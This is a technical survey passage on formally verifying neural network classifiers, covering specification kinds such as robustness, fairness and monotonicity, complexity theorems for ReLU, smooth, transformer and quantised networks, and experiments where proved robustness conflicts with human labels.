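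Loan applications and patient records lie in between. Each column has a name and a unit, so an expert can write a condition such as "income above 50,000", which nobody can do for a single pixel. A complete specification is still usually missing, because the columns don't determine the outcome. Two loan applicants with identical entries can differ in whether they repay.

### Smith's argument about models

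Ordinary programs have a related problem, which Smith (1985) illustrates in *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles after its radar signals reflected off the rising moon. Smith saw no reason to think that proving the program correct would have prevented the alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so their specification would probably have omitted it, and the program could have met that specification and still raised the alarm.

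Smith argues that the program and its specification both describe a simplified model of the world. A proof shows that the two descriptions agree, which Smith wanted to call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. It doesn't show whether the model fits the world. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later took the same view and added, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

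Smith also showed how a specification can miss its author's intention. Suppose a program must split a number C into A and B with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, and the proof of its correctness is valid. If the specification's author then rules out 1 as a factor, the next version might return −1 and −14 when given 14. Such repairs soon come to an end in arithmetic but may not elsewhere, as Smith illustrated with a contract for a refrigerator. The contract fixes the temperature, power, price and volume, but it doesn't rule out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens, or state that a customer who puts a running toaster inside has no grounds for complaint.

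For a classifier, the box of images within 0.1 of a handwritten 7 is a model, in Smith's sense, of "pictures that still show this 7". A solver can prove that the label is constant in the box, but not that everything in the box looks like a 7, or that the box contains the 7s the network will be given. Labelled test photographs provide evidence about this, because a camera took them and a person looked at them. Smith likewise called a proof "at best added insurance" beside experience of a program in use. Simulator tests are no substitute, since they rely on the same kind of model as the proof.

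The argument applies to every specification, so it can't show that proofs are worthless. Smith thought models had the best chance in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and properties are clearly defined in advance. Smith's examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Collision avoidance is close to such a domain, unlike street photographs.

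### Kinds of property and a simple test

Many properties weaker than correctness can be written as formulas. In 2018 Seshia and colleagues collected those in the literature and sorted them by meaning. For a single trained classifier, the main kinds are robustness, relations between input and output, invariance under changes that preserve meaning, monotonicity, fairness, and assumptions about the distribution of inputs. They also sorted properties by how many runs of the network it takes to show a violation. One run is enough for a rule about single inputs, but monotonicity takes two, and statistical fairness concerns a whole population. Properties that need more than one run are called hyperproperties. Later lists, such as the one in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), add the equivalence of two networks and newer forms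 of robustness.

A quick test of a property's strength is whether the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, satisfies it. If it does, the property may still be useful, but it can't define correctness for a task with more than one label. Smith's program that always returns 1 and C tests the factoring specification in the same way.

### Four formulas for local robustness

"Robustness" refers to several different properties. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguish four formulas that researchers use in training or verification. In each, c is a given input, y is its true label, and the condition must hold for every x with |x − c| ≤ ε.

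```
classification robustness:         class(f(x)) = y
strong classification robustness:  probability of y in f(x) > η
standard robustness:               |f(x) − f(c)| ≤ δ
Lipschitz robustness:              |f(x) − f(c)| ≤ L·|x − c|
```

The two-input network of the previous section shows how these robustness properties differ. In this example, c = (0.6, 0.2) has true label A, ε = 0.1, and distance is the largest change in any one number. The smallest margin in the box is 0.1, so classification robustness holds. Softmax turns that margin into a probability of about 0.525 for A, so strong classification robustness holds for η = 0.52 but fails for η = 0.53. Neither score changes by more than twice the change in the inputs, so Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 2 and standard robustness holds with δ = 0.2.

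Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5, but with a lower η another label may have the highest probability. Standard robustness doesn't guarantee a stable label. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 0.001 doesn't change the label of any input, so (0.6, 0.4) is still labelled B. Within a distance of 0.2 from that input, no score changes by more than 0.0004, so the scaled network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.0004 even though the label changes within that distance. If the scores are multiplied by 100 instead, the label stays constant within a distance of 0.1, but the scores can change by 20.

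Casadio and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They trained networks with 100 hidden ReLUs on images of clothing and of traffic signs, and used Marabou to check the formulas on test images. The table gives the percentage of images for which each formula held.

| Training aimed at | Clothing, classification | Clothing, standard | Signs, classification | Signs, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
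| accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image. The traffic-sign network in the last row is robust on 97% of images under one formula and on 4.5% under another, so a robustness figure means little without its formula.

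The formulas also differ in where the label comes from. The usual definition of local robustness requires only that the network give c's neighbours the same label it gives c, so a constant classifier passes on every image. If the formula instead contains the true label y, a constant classifier passes only on images with that label, which are a tenth of a balanced set with ten labels. A formula with y specifies correctness, but only at c and its neighbours, and only because a person has labelled c.

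Even then, it assumes that every image within ε of c should have the same label. Casadio and colleagues point out that datasets contain uncertain images, where a small change to the image should ideally change its class.

### Robustness everywhere

A natural next step is to drop the chosen input and require stability over the whole input domain:

```
for all x and x':  |x − x'| ≤ ε  implies  class(f(x)) = class(f(x'))
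```

If the domain is a full box of real-valued inputs, only constant classifiers satisfy this formula. Any two inputs in the box can be joined by a chain of steps no longer than ε, and no step may change the label, so both inputs must have the same label. A useful classifier must assign different labels to some inputs, so Seshia and colleagues require only that the two outputs be similar in some suitable sense, which can mean close scores instead of equal labels.

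Confidence-based robustness, one of the newer forms that Cordeiro and colleagues list, allows unstable labels only near the decision boundary. With a confidence threshold κ, it can take this form:

```
|x − x'| ≤ ε and confidence(f(x)) > κ  implies  class(f(x)) = class(f(x'))
```

Non-constant classifiers can satisfy this formula, but so can a useless classifier whose scores are so small that its confidence never exceeds κ. The premise is then always false, so the formula holds whatever the labels are.

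### Changes that preserve meaning

A box around an image allows each pixel to change independently, which rarely happens in practice. A more realistic property names a set T of transformations:

```
for all t in T:  class(f(t(c))) = class(f(c))
```

A change of brightness adds the same number to every pixel. The box of size 0.1 contains all the images made by adding up to 0.1 in this way, along with a vast number of speckled ones, so a proof for the box covers these brightness changes. But turning a thin pen stroke by a few degrees changes some pixels from black to white, which puts the rotated image far outside the box, so the proof does not cover such rotations.

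Seshia and colleagues define semantic invariance by dividing all inputs into equivalence classes and requiring the same answer for every input in a class. Their example is a detector whose answer shouldn't depend on where in the image a car appears. Rotated digits don't fit this scheme because small rotations add up. If every digit shares a class with its slightly rotated copies, 6 ends up in the same class as 9. The formula above avoids this by limiting how far each original image can be rotated.

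The same form works for text. Albarghouthi's T replaces a word with a synonym from a thesaurus, so a classifier of film reviews must treat "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable" alike. The thesaurus becomes part of the specification, so an entry that is wrong in context makes the requirement wrong too.

Every such property covers only what is in T. Albarghouthi lists desirable properties for images, covering contrast, rotations, filters and white balance, and concludes that people have to choose some because they can't specify everything. A constant classifier satisfies such a property for any T. Seshia and colleagues suggest comparing scenes instead of images, so that the network must give similar outputs on images rendered from similar scenes. This again requires an accurate simulator.

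### Monotonicity and protected attributes

Monotonicity says that an increase in some input never lowers the output:

```
for all x and x':  x ≤ x'  implies  f(x) ≤ f(x')
```

A bank shouldn't reject one loan applicant and accept another who earns less but is otherwise identical. This property is called monotonicity. Albarghouthi's examples are a house price that shouldn't fall as floor area grows and a surgical risk that shouldn't fall with age. Monotonicity fixes the direction of the effect but not the threshold for approval, so a bank that approves every applicant satisfies it, as does one that approves only millionaires.

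The simplest formula for independence from a protected attribute, such as sex, also compares two inputs:

```
for all x and x' that differ only in the protected attribute:  f(x) = f(x')
```

Any classifier that never reads the attribute satisfies the formula. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, notes that ignoring the attribute often doesn't make a classifier fair, because seemingly neutral features correlate with it. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group and 20% in another live in a certain district. A classifier that approves exactly the residents of that district satisfies the formula, but it approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

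Demographic parity compares the approval rates directly:

```
| Pr(approve | group 0) − Pr(approve | group 1) |  ≤  ε
```

The example fails this for any ε below 0.6. The formula contains probabilities, so a proof also needs a distribution of applicants, which somebody has to estimate from data. Neither formula includes whether an applicant would repay. Rejecting everyone satisfies both, and approving applicants by coin toss satisfies parity.

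### Domain rules, reference models and abstention

A domain rule has the usual form of a precondition and a postcondition: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)). Under one rule for the collision-avoidance networks, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Another, from the previous section, caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500 for some distant intruders. The network recommends the action with the lowest score. A network that always outputs 0 for "strong left", 100 for "clear of conflict" and 200 for every other action satisfies both rules, but it always advises "strong left", so an aircraft following its advice would fly in circles.

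Unlike the properties above, a set of rules can exclude every constant classifier. Albarghouthi gives the rule that an aircraft should turn right if an intruder approaches from the left. This rule and its mirror image together require two different answers. But rules don't constrain the classifier on inputs they don't cover, and writing them requires an expert, who may overlook cases. Several verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, think that specification is harder than verification.

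Physics can also supply rules. A network that predicts the motion of a pendulum should never predict an increase in the pendulum's total energy. But a network that always predicts no change in position or speed also satisfies this rule.

Equivalence compares the classifier with another model g, such as the larger network that it replaces:

```
for all x:  class(f(x)) = class(g(x))
```

An equivalent classifier repeats g's errors as well as its correct answers, and two copies of the same constant classifier satisfy the formula. Equivalence also requires agreement on every input, which is unnecessary because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. Albarghouthi's weaker version requires agreement only near a finite set of chosen images. If g is a trusted table of rules, however, equivalence is as good as correctness, so the central argument is weak for such tasks.

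Some classifiers have an extra answer, "don't know", for unfamiliar inputs. With R for the region where the classifier should answer, the property is:

```
for all x outside R:  f(x) = "don't know"
```

For medical records, R could be "age between 18 and 90, and no missing entries". For photographs, R would have to describe every picture the network is meant to handle. Girard-Satabin and colleagues hold that nobody can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs to a perception system. A classifier that never answers satisfies the formula for any R. Requiring an answer for every input in R doesn't help much, since the classifier can always give the same label.

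### Accuracy as a logical formula

All the properties so far can be stated without saying what the right label is. Kawamoto (2019), in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, instead wrote measures of accuracy as formulas. The 2020 version simplified the treatment of fairness and added a formula for errors on unseen data. The logic extends statistical epistemic logic, in which a "possible world" is a dataset. Each item contains an input, the correct label and the classifier's answer. The correct label comes from an oracle, which for photographs may be a human.

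For a pedestrian detector, let c(x) mean that the classifier finds a pedestrian in x, and h(x) that a human finds one. The formula P_I φ means that the share of items satisfying φ lies in the interval I. The sign ⊃ restricts the dataset to the items that satisfy the formula on its left.

```
accuracy:   P_I ( c(x) ↔ h(x) )
precision:  c(x) ⊃ P_I h(x)
recall:     h(x) ⊃ P_I c(x)
```

Suppose four of ten photographs show a pedestrian, and the classifier finds three of them and raises one false alarm. It is right about eight photographs, so its accuracy is 0.8. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, and its recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, are both 0.75. A classifier that always reports a pedestrian has a recall of 1, but its precision and accuracy are only 0.4.

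Kawamoto can attach conditions to these formulas, for instance that recall is 0.95 on sunny days and 0.8 on snowy ones. Another operator, K, requires a formula to hold in every dataset that results from moving each input by at most ε. Robustness then means that the recall formula still holds after such changes. Kawamoto points out that K can also be applied to the other measures. A car needs robust recall to avoid hitting people, and robust precision to avoid braking suddenly when no one is there and being hit from behind.

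These formulas come closest to correctness because they contain h, but this also means that no solver can prove them for new images. On a finite labelled dataset, a computer can check them in time proportional to the number of items, but this is ordinary testing in logical notation. Correctness would require good accuracy on every possible dataset, which Kawamoto accepts nobody can check. Kawamoto also accepts that some basic statements, such as "this image shows a panda", have no mathematical definition. The robustness formula has the same difficulty, since it refers to the human's verdict on every altered image. Verifiers avoid this by assuming that the label stays the same within ε, which replaces h with a distance.

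### Properties in the wrong units

A property worth proving must still be translated for the verifier without changing its meaning. People state requirements in metres, years or words, but networks take lists of numbers that other software has rescaled. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, models the whole component as three functions applied in sequence. An embedding e turns the real quantities into network inputs, the network f computes its output, and an unembedding u turns that output back into something meaningful. The requirement applies to all three functions together, but the verifier analyses only f. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to link the requirement to what is verified about f.

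Their example is a car that a cross-wind pushes about on a straight road six metres wide. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, p and q, of the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change y in its sideways velocity. The controller must meet this condition:

```
if p and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25
```

The network never sees metres. The surrounding software first maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, with x0 = (p + 4)/8 and x1 = (q + 4)/8. Replacing p with 8·x0 − 4, and q likewise, gives the condition that the verifier has to check:

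```
if x0 and x1 both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625,
then 2.75 < y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 < 5.25
```

Someone who knows about roads would not recognise this as a safety requirement, and an error in it is easy to miss. Suppose the deployed software actually maps −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1. When both readings are 3 metres, the network receives 0.8 twice, which the verifier's condition treats as 2.4 metres. An output of y = −1.2 passes, because 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. The real value is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which breaks the requirement. The proof about the network is valid, but it assumes a different scaling from the one the deployed software uses.

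Alberti and colleagues note that such normalisation is common, that it usually happens while the software runs, outside the network file, and that VNN-LIB does not describe it. CAISAR adds the conversion to the network's graph. Vehicle instead lets the user write the embedding in the specification, and its compiler converts the condition to network units. The compiler produced the numbers above as two queries for Marabou.

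Rescaling is easier to specify than discrete inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input with the two values "Yes" and "No", encoded as 0 and 1. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such input can double the number of cases the solver has to check, so ten of them can produce up to 1,024 cases. The usual shortcut is to allow any value in the range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof for this larger set is still valid because the set includes 0 and 1, but the solver may also return a counterexample such as x = 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

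### Whether better languages would help

Cordeiro and colleagues blame much of this on specification languages. Their criticisms of VNN-LIB include its restriction to one network and its missing semantics, which were also among the reasons for version 2.0. They also object to its verbosity, since a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for one image dataset.

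A team that wants to train a network for a property, verify it, and use the result in a larger proof normally writes the property three times, once for each of three tools. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the team then has only informal judgement to support the claim that the three versions agree. Vehicle generates the training objective, the solver queries and a statement in the proof assistant Agda from a single specification.

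Cordeiro and colleagues list five things verification tools should provide: precise semantics, support for handling the embedding gap, support for handling the implementation gap between real-number proofs and running code, checkable proof certificates, and a link to training. None of the existing tools they compared provided all five. They suggest a single language with dependent types, which can include facts such as the dimensions of an array. The compiler would then reject a specification that applies a network to an image of the wrong size.

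Such a language would remove translation errors, but it wouldn't supply the missing definition of a stop sign. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the "data manifold", the set of inputs that a network will actually meet in use, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on other inputs. In most cases, however, this set has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each labelled training example, and both CAISAR and Vehicle can read the examples directly from a dataset. The specification then places no requirement on a photograph that is far from all of these examples.

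## Theorems on what can and cannot be decided

### The decision boundary and the abstain label

The previous section showed that only a constant classifier is robust at every point of a box. A short proof also shows where robustness fails. Suppose that a classifier's scores vary continuously with the input, that a path inside the domain connects any two inputs, and that the classifier labels one input A and another B. On a path from the first input to the second, let p be the point where the label first stops being A. Some inputs at or arbitrarily near p have label A and others have a different label, so the classifier is not robust at p for any ε. Because the scores are continuous, the two highest scores at p are equal. For a fixed ε, the classifier also fails to be robust at every input closer than ε to p, since the region around that input contains p and all inputs sufficiently close to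 p.

In the two-input network used earlier, part of the boundary is the line x2 = 0.35. With x1 = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, every input with x2 between 0.25 and 0.45 fails. Training can move this strip but can't remove it unless the network stops using one of its labels. The proof doesn't show that any realistic input lies in the strip.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the strip a label of its own, ⊥, which means that the network abstains. Their global property requires two nearby inputs to share a label only if the network answers on both:

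```
for all x and x':  |x − x'| ≤ ε  implies
    F(x) = F(x')  or  F(x) = ⊥  or  F(x') = ⊥
```

The construction needs a Lipschitz bound K for each score. Within a distance ε, the score of the chosen label j can fall by at most K_j·ε, and a rival score i can rise by at most K_i·ε. The network outputs j only if its score exceeds each rival score i by more than (K_i + K_j)·ε, and otherwise outputs ⊥. Any output other than ⊥ guarantees that the original network is locally robust at that input. Running this check with ε/2 gives the global property for ε. If two inputs at most ε apart received different labels, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, and local robustness at the two inputs would require it to have both labels.

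The small network's lead at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.3 and both bounds are 2, so it returns an answer only if ε is below 0.075, half the true limit. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the slope of the margin directly. That slope is at most 2 here, which gives the exact limit of 0.15.

A network that always abstains satisfies the global property, so accuracy has to come from training. Leino and colleagues achieved 63% verified robust accuracy on handwritten digits at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. The midpoint argument also limits what any training can achieve. If two images with different true labels lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be correct and robust at both.

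### NP-completeness for ReLU networks

The following theorems set different kinds of limits on verification tools, whereas the boundary theorem applies to classifiers regardless of the tool used. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. Many decidable problems have no known algorithm that is fast on every instance. A fast method such as interval bounds may also be unable to prove a true property that a slower method can prove.

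An algorithm exists for verifying ReLU networks, and the open question is how fast it can be done. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. Their theorem covers networks with rational weights and piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs. The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition and produces an output that satisfies the output condition. Each condition is a conjunction of linear inequalities.

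One half of the theorem is that every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, but they didn't show that some counterexample has few enough digits to be checked that quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing these states leaves only linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A standard theorem about linear inequalities then shows that some counterexample does have few enough digits. It also follows that the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

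The other half is that a fast verifier would solve every problem with such certificates. Showing this for 3SAT is enough, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. An example is the pair of clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c", with 1 standing for true and 0 for false.

```
p1 := max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
p2 := max(0, a + c − b − 1)
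y  := |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| − p1 − p2
```

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, since |a − 0.5| = max(0, a − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − a). The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the verifier must decide whether y can reach 1.5. Each absolute value is at most 0.5 and reaches it only at 0 or 1, so y stays below 1.5 if any input is fractional. When all inputs are 0 or 1, p1 is zero exactly when the first clause is true, and p2 is zero exactly when the second is true. The output therefore reaches 1.5 exactly when the inputs satisfy both clauses, for example when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The original proof used a different unit to exclude fractional inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that this unit accepts every value from 0 to 1.

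This network has one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness doesn't depend on depth. Sälzer and Lange show that the hardness also persists when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They conclude that a fast exact method is unlikely to exist for any useful class of networks. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the difficulty of robustness questions also depends on how distance is measured, and it leaves the exact difficulty of one such question open for ReLU networks.

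To prove a property, a verifier must show that no counterexample exists. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classifies this form of the problem as coNP-complete. This means that a false property always has a short refutation, but some true properties have no short proof in any proof system unless NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

### Smooth units and Tarski's question

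A network of sigmoids can't be split into a finite list of linear cases, so the algorithm above no longer applies. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Mathematicians have asked since the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists when statements can also contain the exponential function, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, from April 2026, lists the question as open.

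In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists if and only if one exists for verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units. Tanh is S-shaped, like the sigmoid, and NLReLU(x) is ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction is a simple translation. To remove a sigmoid y = σ(x), one writes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and similar equations replace the other units. The reverse direction is harder because a network multiplies only by fixed weights, whereas Tarski's statements multiply variables. Logarithms solve this, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. Isac and colleagues build the logarithm from the network's own units, for x between 0 and 1:

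```
σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
  = [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
  = ln x
```

A formula can refer to σ⁻¹(x) by asking for a number whose sigmoid is x.

The reverse direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only the more common units, a positive answer to Tarski's question would give a verification algorithm, but a negative answer would not rule one out. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

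The open question matters less in practice than it may seem. If the inputs form a closed box and the property requires a positive margin, a program can calculate the smallest margin with increasing precision until it can determine its sign. It runs forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero. Allowing a small error removes this case, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the error-tolerant problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The exact problem can be harder. For several other smooth units, including arctan, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

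### Transformers and inputs of any length

A text classifier may have to accept inputs of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input at all, meaning that it outputs 1 for some sequence of symbols. Transformer encoders process a sequence using attention, which lets each position combine information from the others. Many verification questions contain this satisfiability question, such as whether an encoder ever accepts a badly formed message.

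This problem is undecidable for the class of encoders in which each position's code may contain the position's number and the sum of all position numbers up to it, attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions, and a small ReLU network may help calculate the scores. Sälzer and colleagues prove this by translating an undecidable tiling problem into encoders. The problem remains undecidable even if the encoder's precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

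No tool for this class can be automatic, sound and complete. A sound tool that sometimes fails to reach an answer is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular encoder. The theorem also doesn't apply to most deployed models, because they limit the input's length. A program can then in principle try every possible input, though with 50,000 symbols there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten. Sälzer and colleagues show that the bounded problem is NP-complete if the size of the problem counts the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it counts only the digits needed to write the limit. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time.

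Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, even without a length limit, because position codes must eventually repeat. But the problem remains NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may use any position code that the arithmetic can represent.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, often 8, to save memory and time. A proof about exact real numbers does not cover the quantised program, so a verifier has to model the rounding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verification with rounding is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists expect such problems to be harder than those in NP.

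The theorem assumes that specifications may apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits, and that the problem gives the number of bits in binary. The proof translates formulas such as "for every u there is a v such that ...". If "for every" applies to k variables, there are 2^k cases. A single value with 2^k bits can hold the choice of v for all of them, and one bitwise operation checks every case at once. The problem stays short because writing the width 2^k takes only about k binary digits. But a formula with 20 such variables needs values of more than a million bits, which no practical network uses.

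Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out what happens without these assumptions.

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| exact weights, with a fixed-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| exact weights, with a floating-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

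The last entry also becomes PSPACE-complete if the exponent of the floating-point format has a constant width. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the specification language and not to quantisation, but their results show that the richer language isn't enough, since the width must also be stated separately in the problem. Verifying the robustness of a network already quantised to 8 bits, which is the usual case, is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic.

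Two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Henzinger and colleagues point out that rounding turns each ReLU into a step function with many steps, which makes methods based on linear inequalities much less efficient.

### Properties that cheap relaxations cannot prove

Interval bounds and straight-line relaxations avoid worst-case search, but in exchange they fail to prove some true properties. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that training cannot remove this limitation for intervals, even when the data are three points on a line.

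Place the points at −2, 0 and 2, with a negative label at both ends and a positive label in the middle. The sign of this function classifies them:

```
f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)
```

The network's output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1. If x ranges from −r to r, however, interval analysis treats both ReLUs as able to equal r at once. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, which proves the label only for r below 0.5. Interval analysis does better on some other networks, but for every ReLU network it fails on some interval that lies strictly within one unit of its point, even though robust networks for these points exist.

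The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are two units apart with alternating labels, and the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each. Interval analysis then can't prove robustness within a distance α for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.1, it fails for 25 or more points, even though the regions around them are far apart.

Mirman and colleagues think these results explain the low certified accuracy of image classifiers. But they cite an earlier theorem that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Therefore, for the three points and any fixed radius below 1, a suitable deeper network exists. The general theorem applies only as the regions come arbitrarily close to touching, so it explains less about images whose classes lie well apart.

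Straight-line relaxations keep track of how values depend on the inputs, but they treat each ReLU separately. According to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that such relaxations can't give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that even the tightest one fails on every ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. The simplest such network shows the problem, with x and y between 0 and 1:

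```
max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y)
```

The argument x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The resulting bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the ReLU removes this error, because the output is then x in one case and y in the other.

Multi-neuron relaxations consider several ReLUs together. Mao and colleagues prove that they have a barrier too, even if the tool computes the tightest possible convex set for each layer. In their example, x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1:

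```
u1 := max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 := max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
y  := |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|
```

The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint (1, 1). A convex set that contains both points must also contain the midpoint, where y = 0. The relaxation therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, although y is always at least 1. Multiplying y by 1,000 makes the error 1,000. Mao and colleagues show that arbitrarily large errors are possible for any number of inputs. Neither considering a fixed number of layers together nor replacing ReLUs with sigmoid or tanh units removes the barrier.

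Unlike the theorem about the larger of two numbers, this one concerns particular networks and doesn't rule out getting exact bounds by rewriting them. Mao and colleagues prove that adding a polynomial number of ReLUs can make the bounds exact without changing the function. Unless P = NP, however, verifying a network this way must take more than polynomial time in the worst case, either to find the extra ReLUs or to compute the convex sets.

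### The worst case and trained networks

NP-completeness describes how hard verification can become across all possible networks and specifications, but it doesn't determine how long verifying a particular network will take. The networks in the proof encode logic problems, and their inputs cover the whole range from 0 to 1. In a robustness query with a small ε, simple bounds may leave only 20 ReLUs undecided, so the verifier would have to solve at most about a million linear problems, however large the network is.

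Training also affects how much a verifier can prove. Casadio and colleagues obtained their gain on clothing images by training for Lipschitz robustness, without using a larger network. But the gain mostly reflects a change in which properties were true, and doesn't show that true ones became easier to prove. Henzinger and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping the network fixed and improving only the encoding. On a 6-bit digit classifier, at the largest distance they tried, the share of queries solved rose from 1% to 56%.

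These theorems also don't guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify. Thousands of ReLUs can remain undecided in a large network, and a network can be deliberately built to encode a 3SAT problem. Only experiments can show which networks a given verifier can handle in reasonable time.

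## Experiments that compare proved properties with correct classification

Local robustness is evidence of correct classification only if every input within ε of an image should have the same label as the image. People can check this assumption by looking at the altered images, and experiments since 2020 have repeatedly found exceptions.

### Digits that changed within the proved distance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The classifier's developers had proved an unusually strong guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it gives the correct label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.4.

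Tramèr and colleagues looked for images within this distance that people would read as a different digit. They wrote a program that takes a test image, finds the most similar image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and uses it to guide changes to the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

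| Largest change per pixel | Made by | People saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered images, so careless labelling can't explain these figures. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the images that the program had altered by 0.4, and so agreed with the people on 63% of them. It agreed with the people on 12% of the images altered by hand.

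The proof contains no mistake. It establishes the first of these two statements, where y is the label of the original image x, whereas a user wants the second:

```
for all x' with |x' − x| ≤ 0.4:  class(f(x')) = y
for all x' with |x' − x| ≤ 0.4:  class(f(x')) = the digit people see in x'
```

A proof that the classifier outputs y for every input in the box shows that it classifies them all correctly only if people would also label every one of them y. If people would label some input differently, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets that input wrong.

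A limit of 0.4 on the change to each pixel is too high for MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 (background) or 1 (pen stroke). A change of 0.4 can fade an existing stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise a new one from 0 to 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, every purely black-and-white digit could become the same uniform grey.

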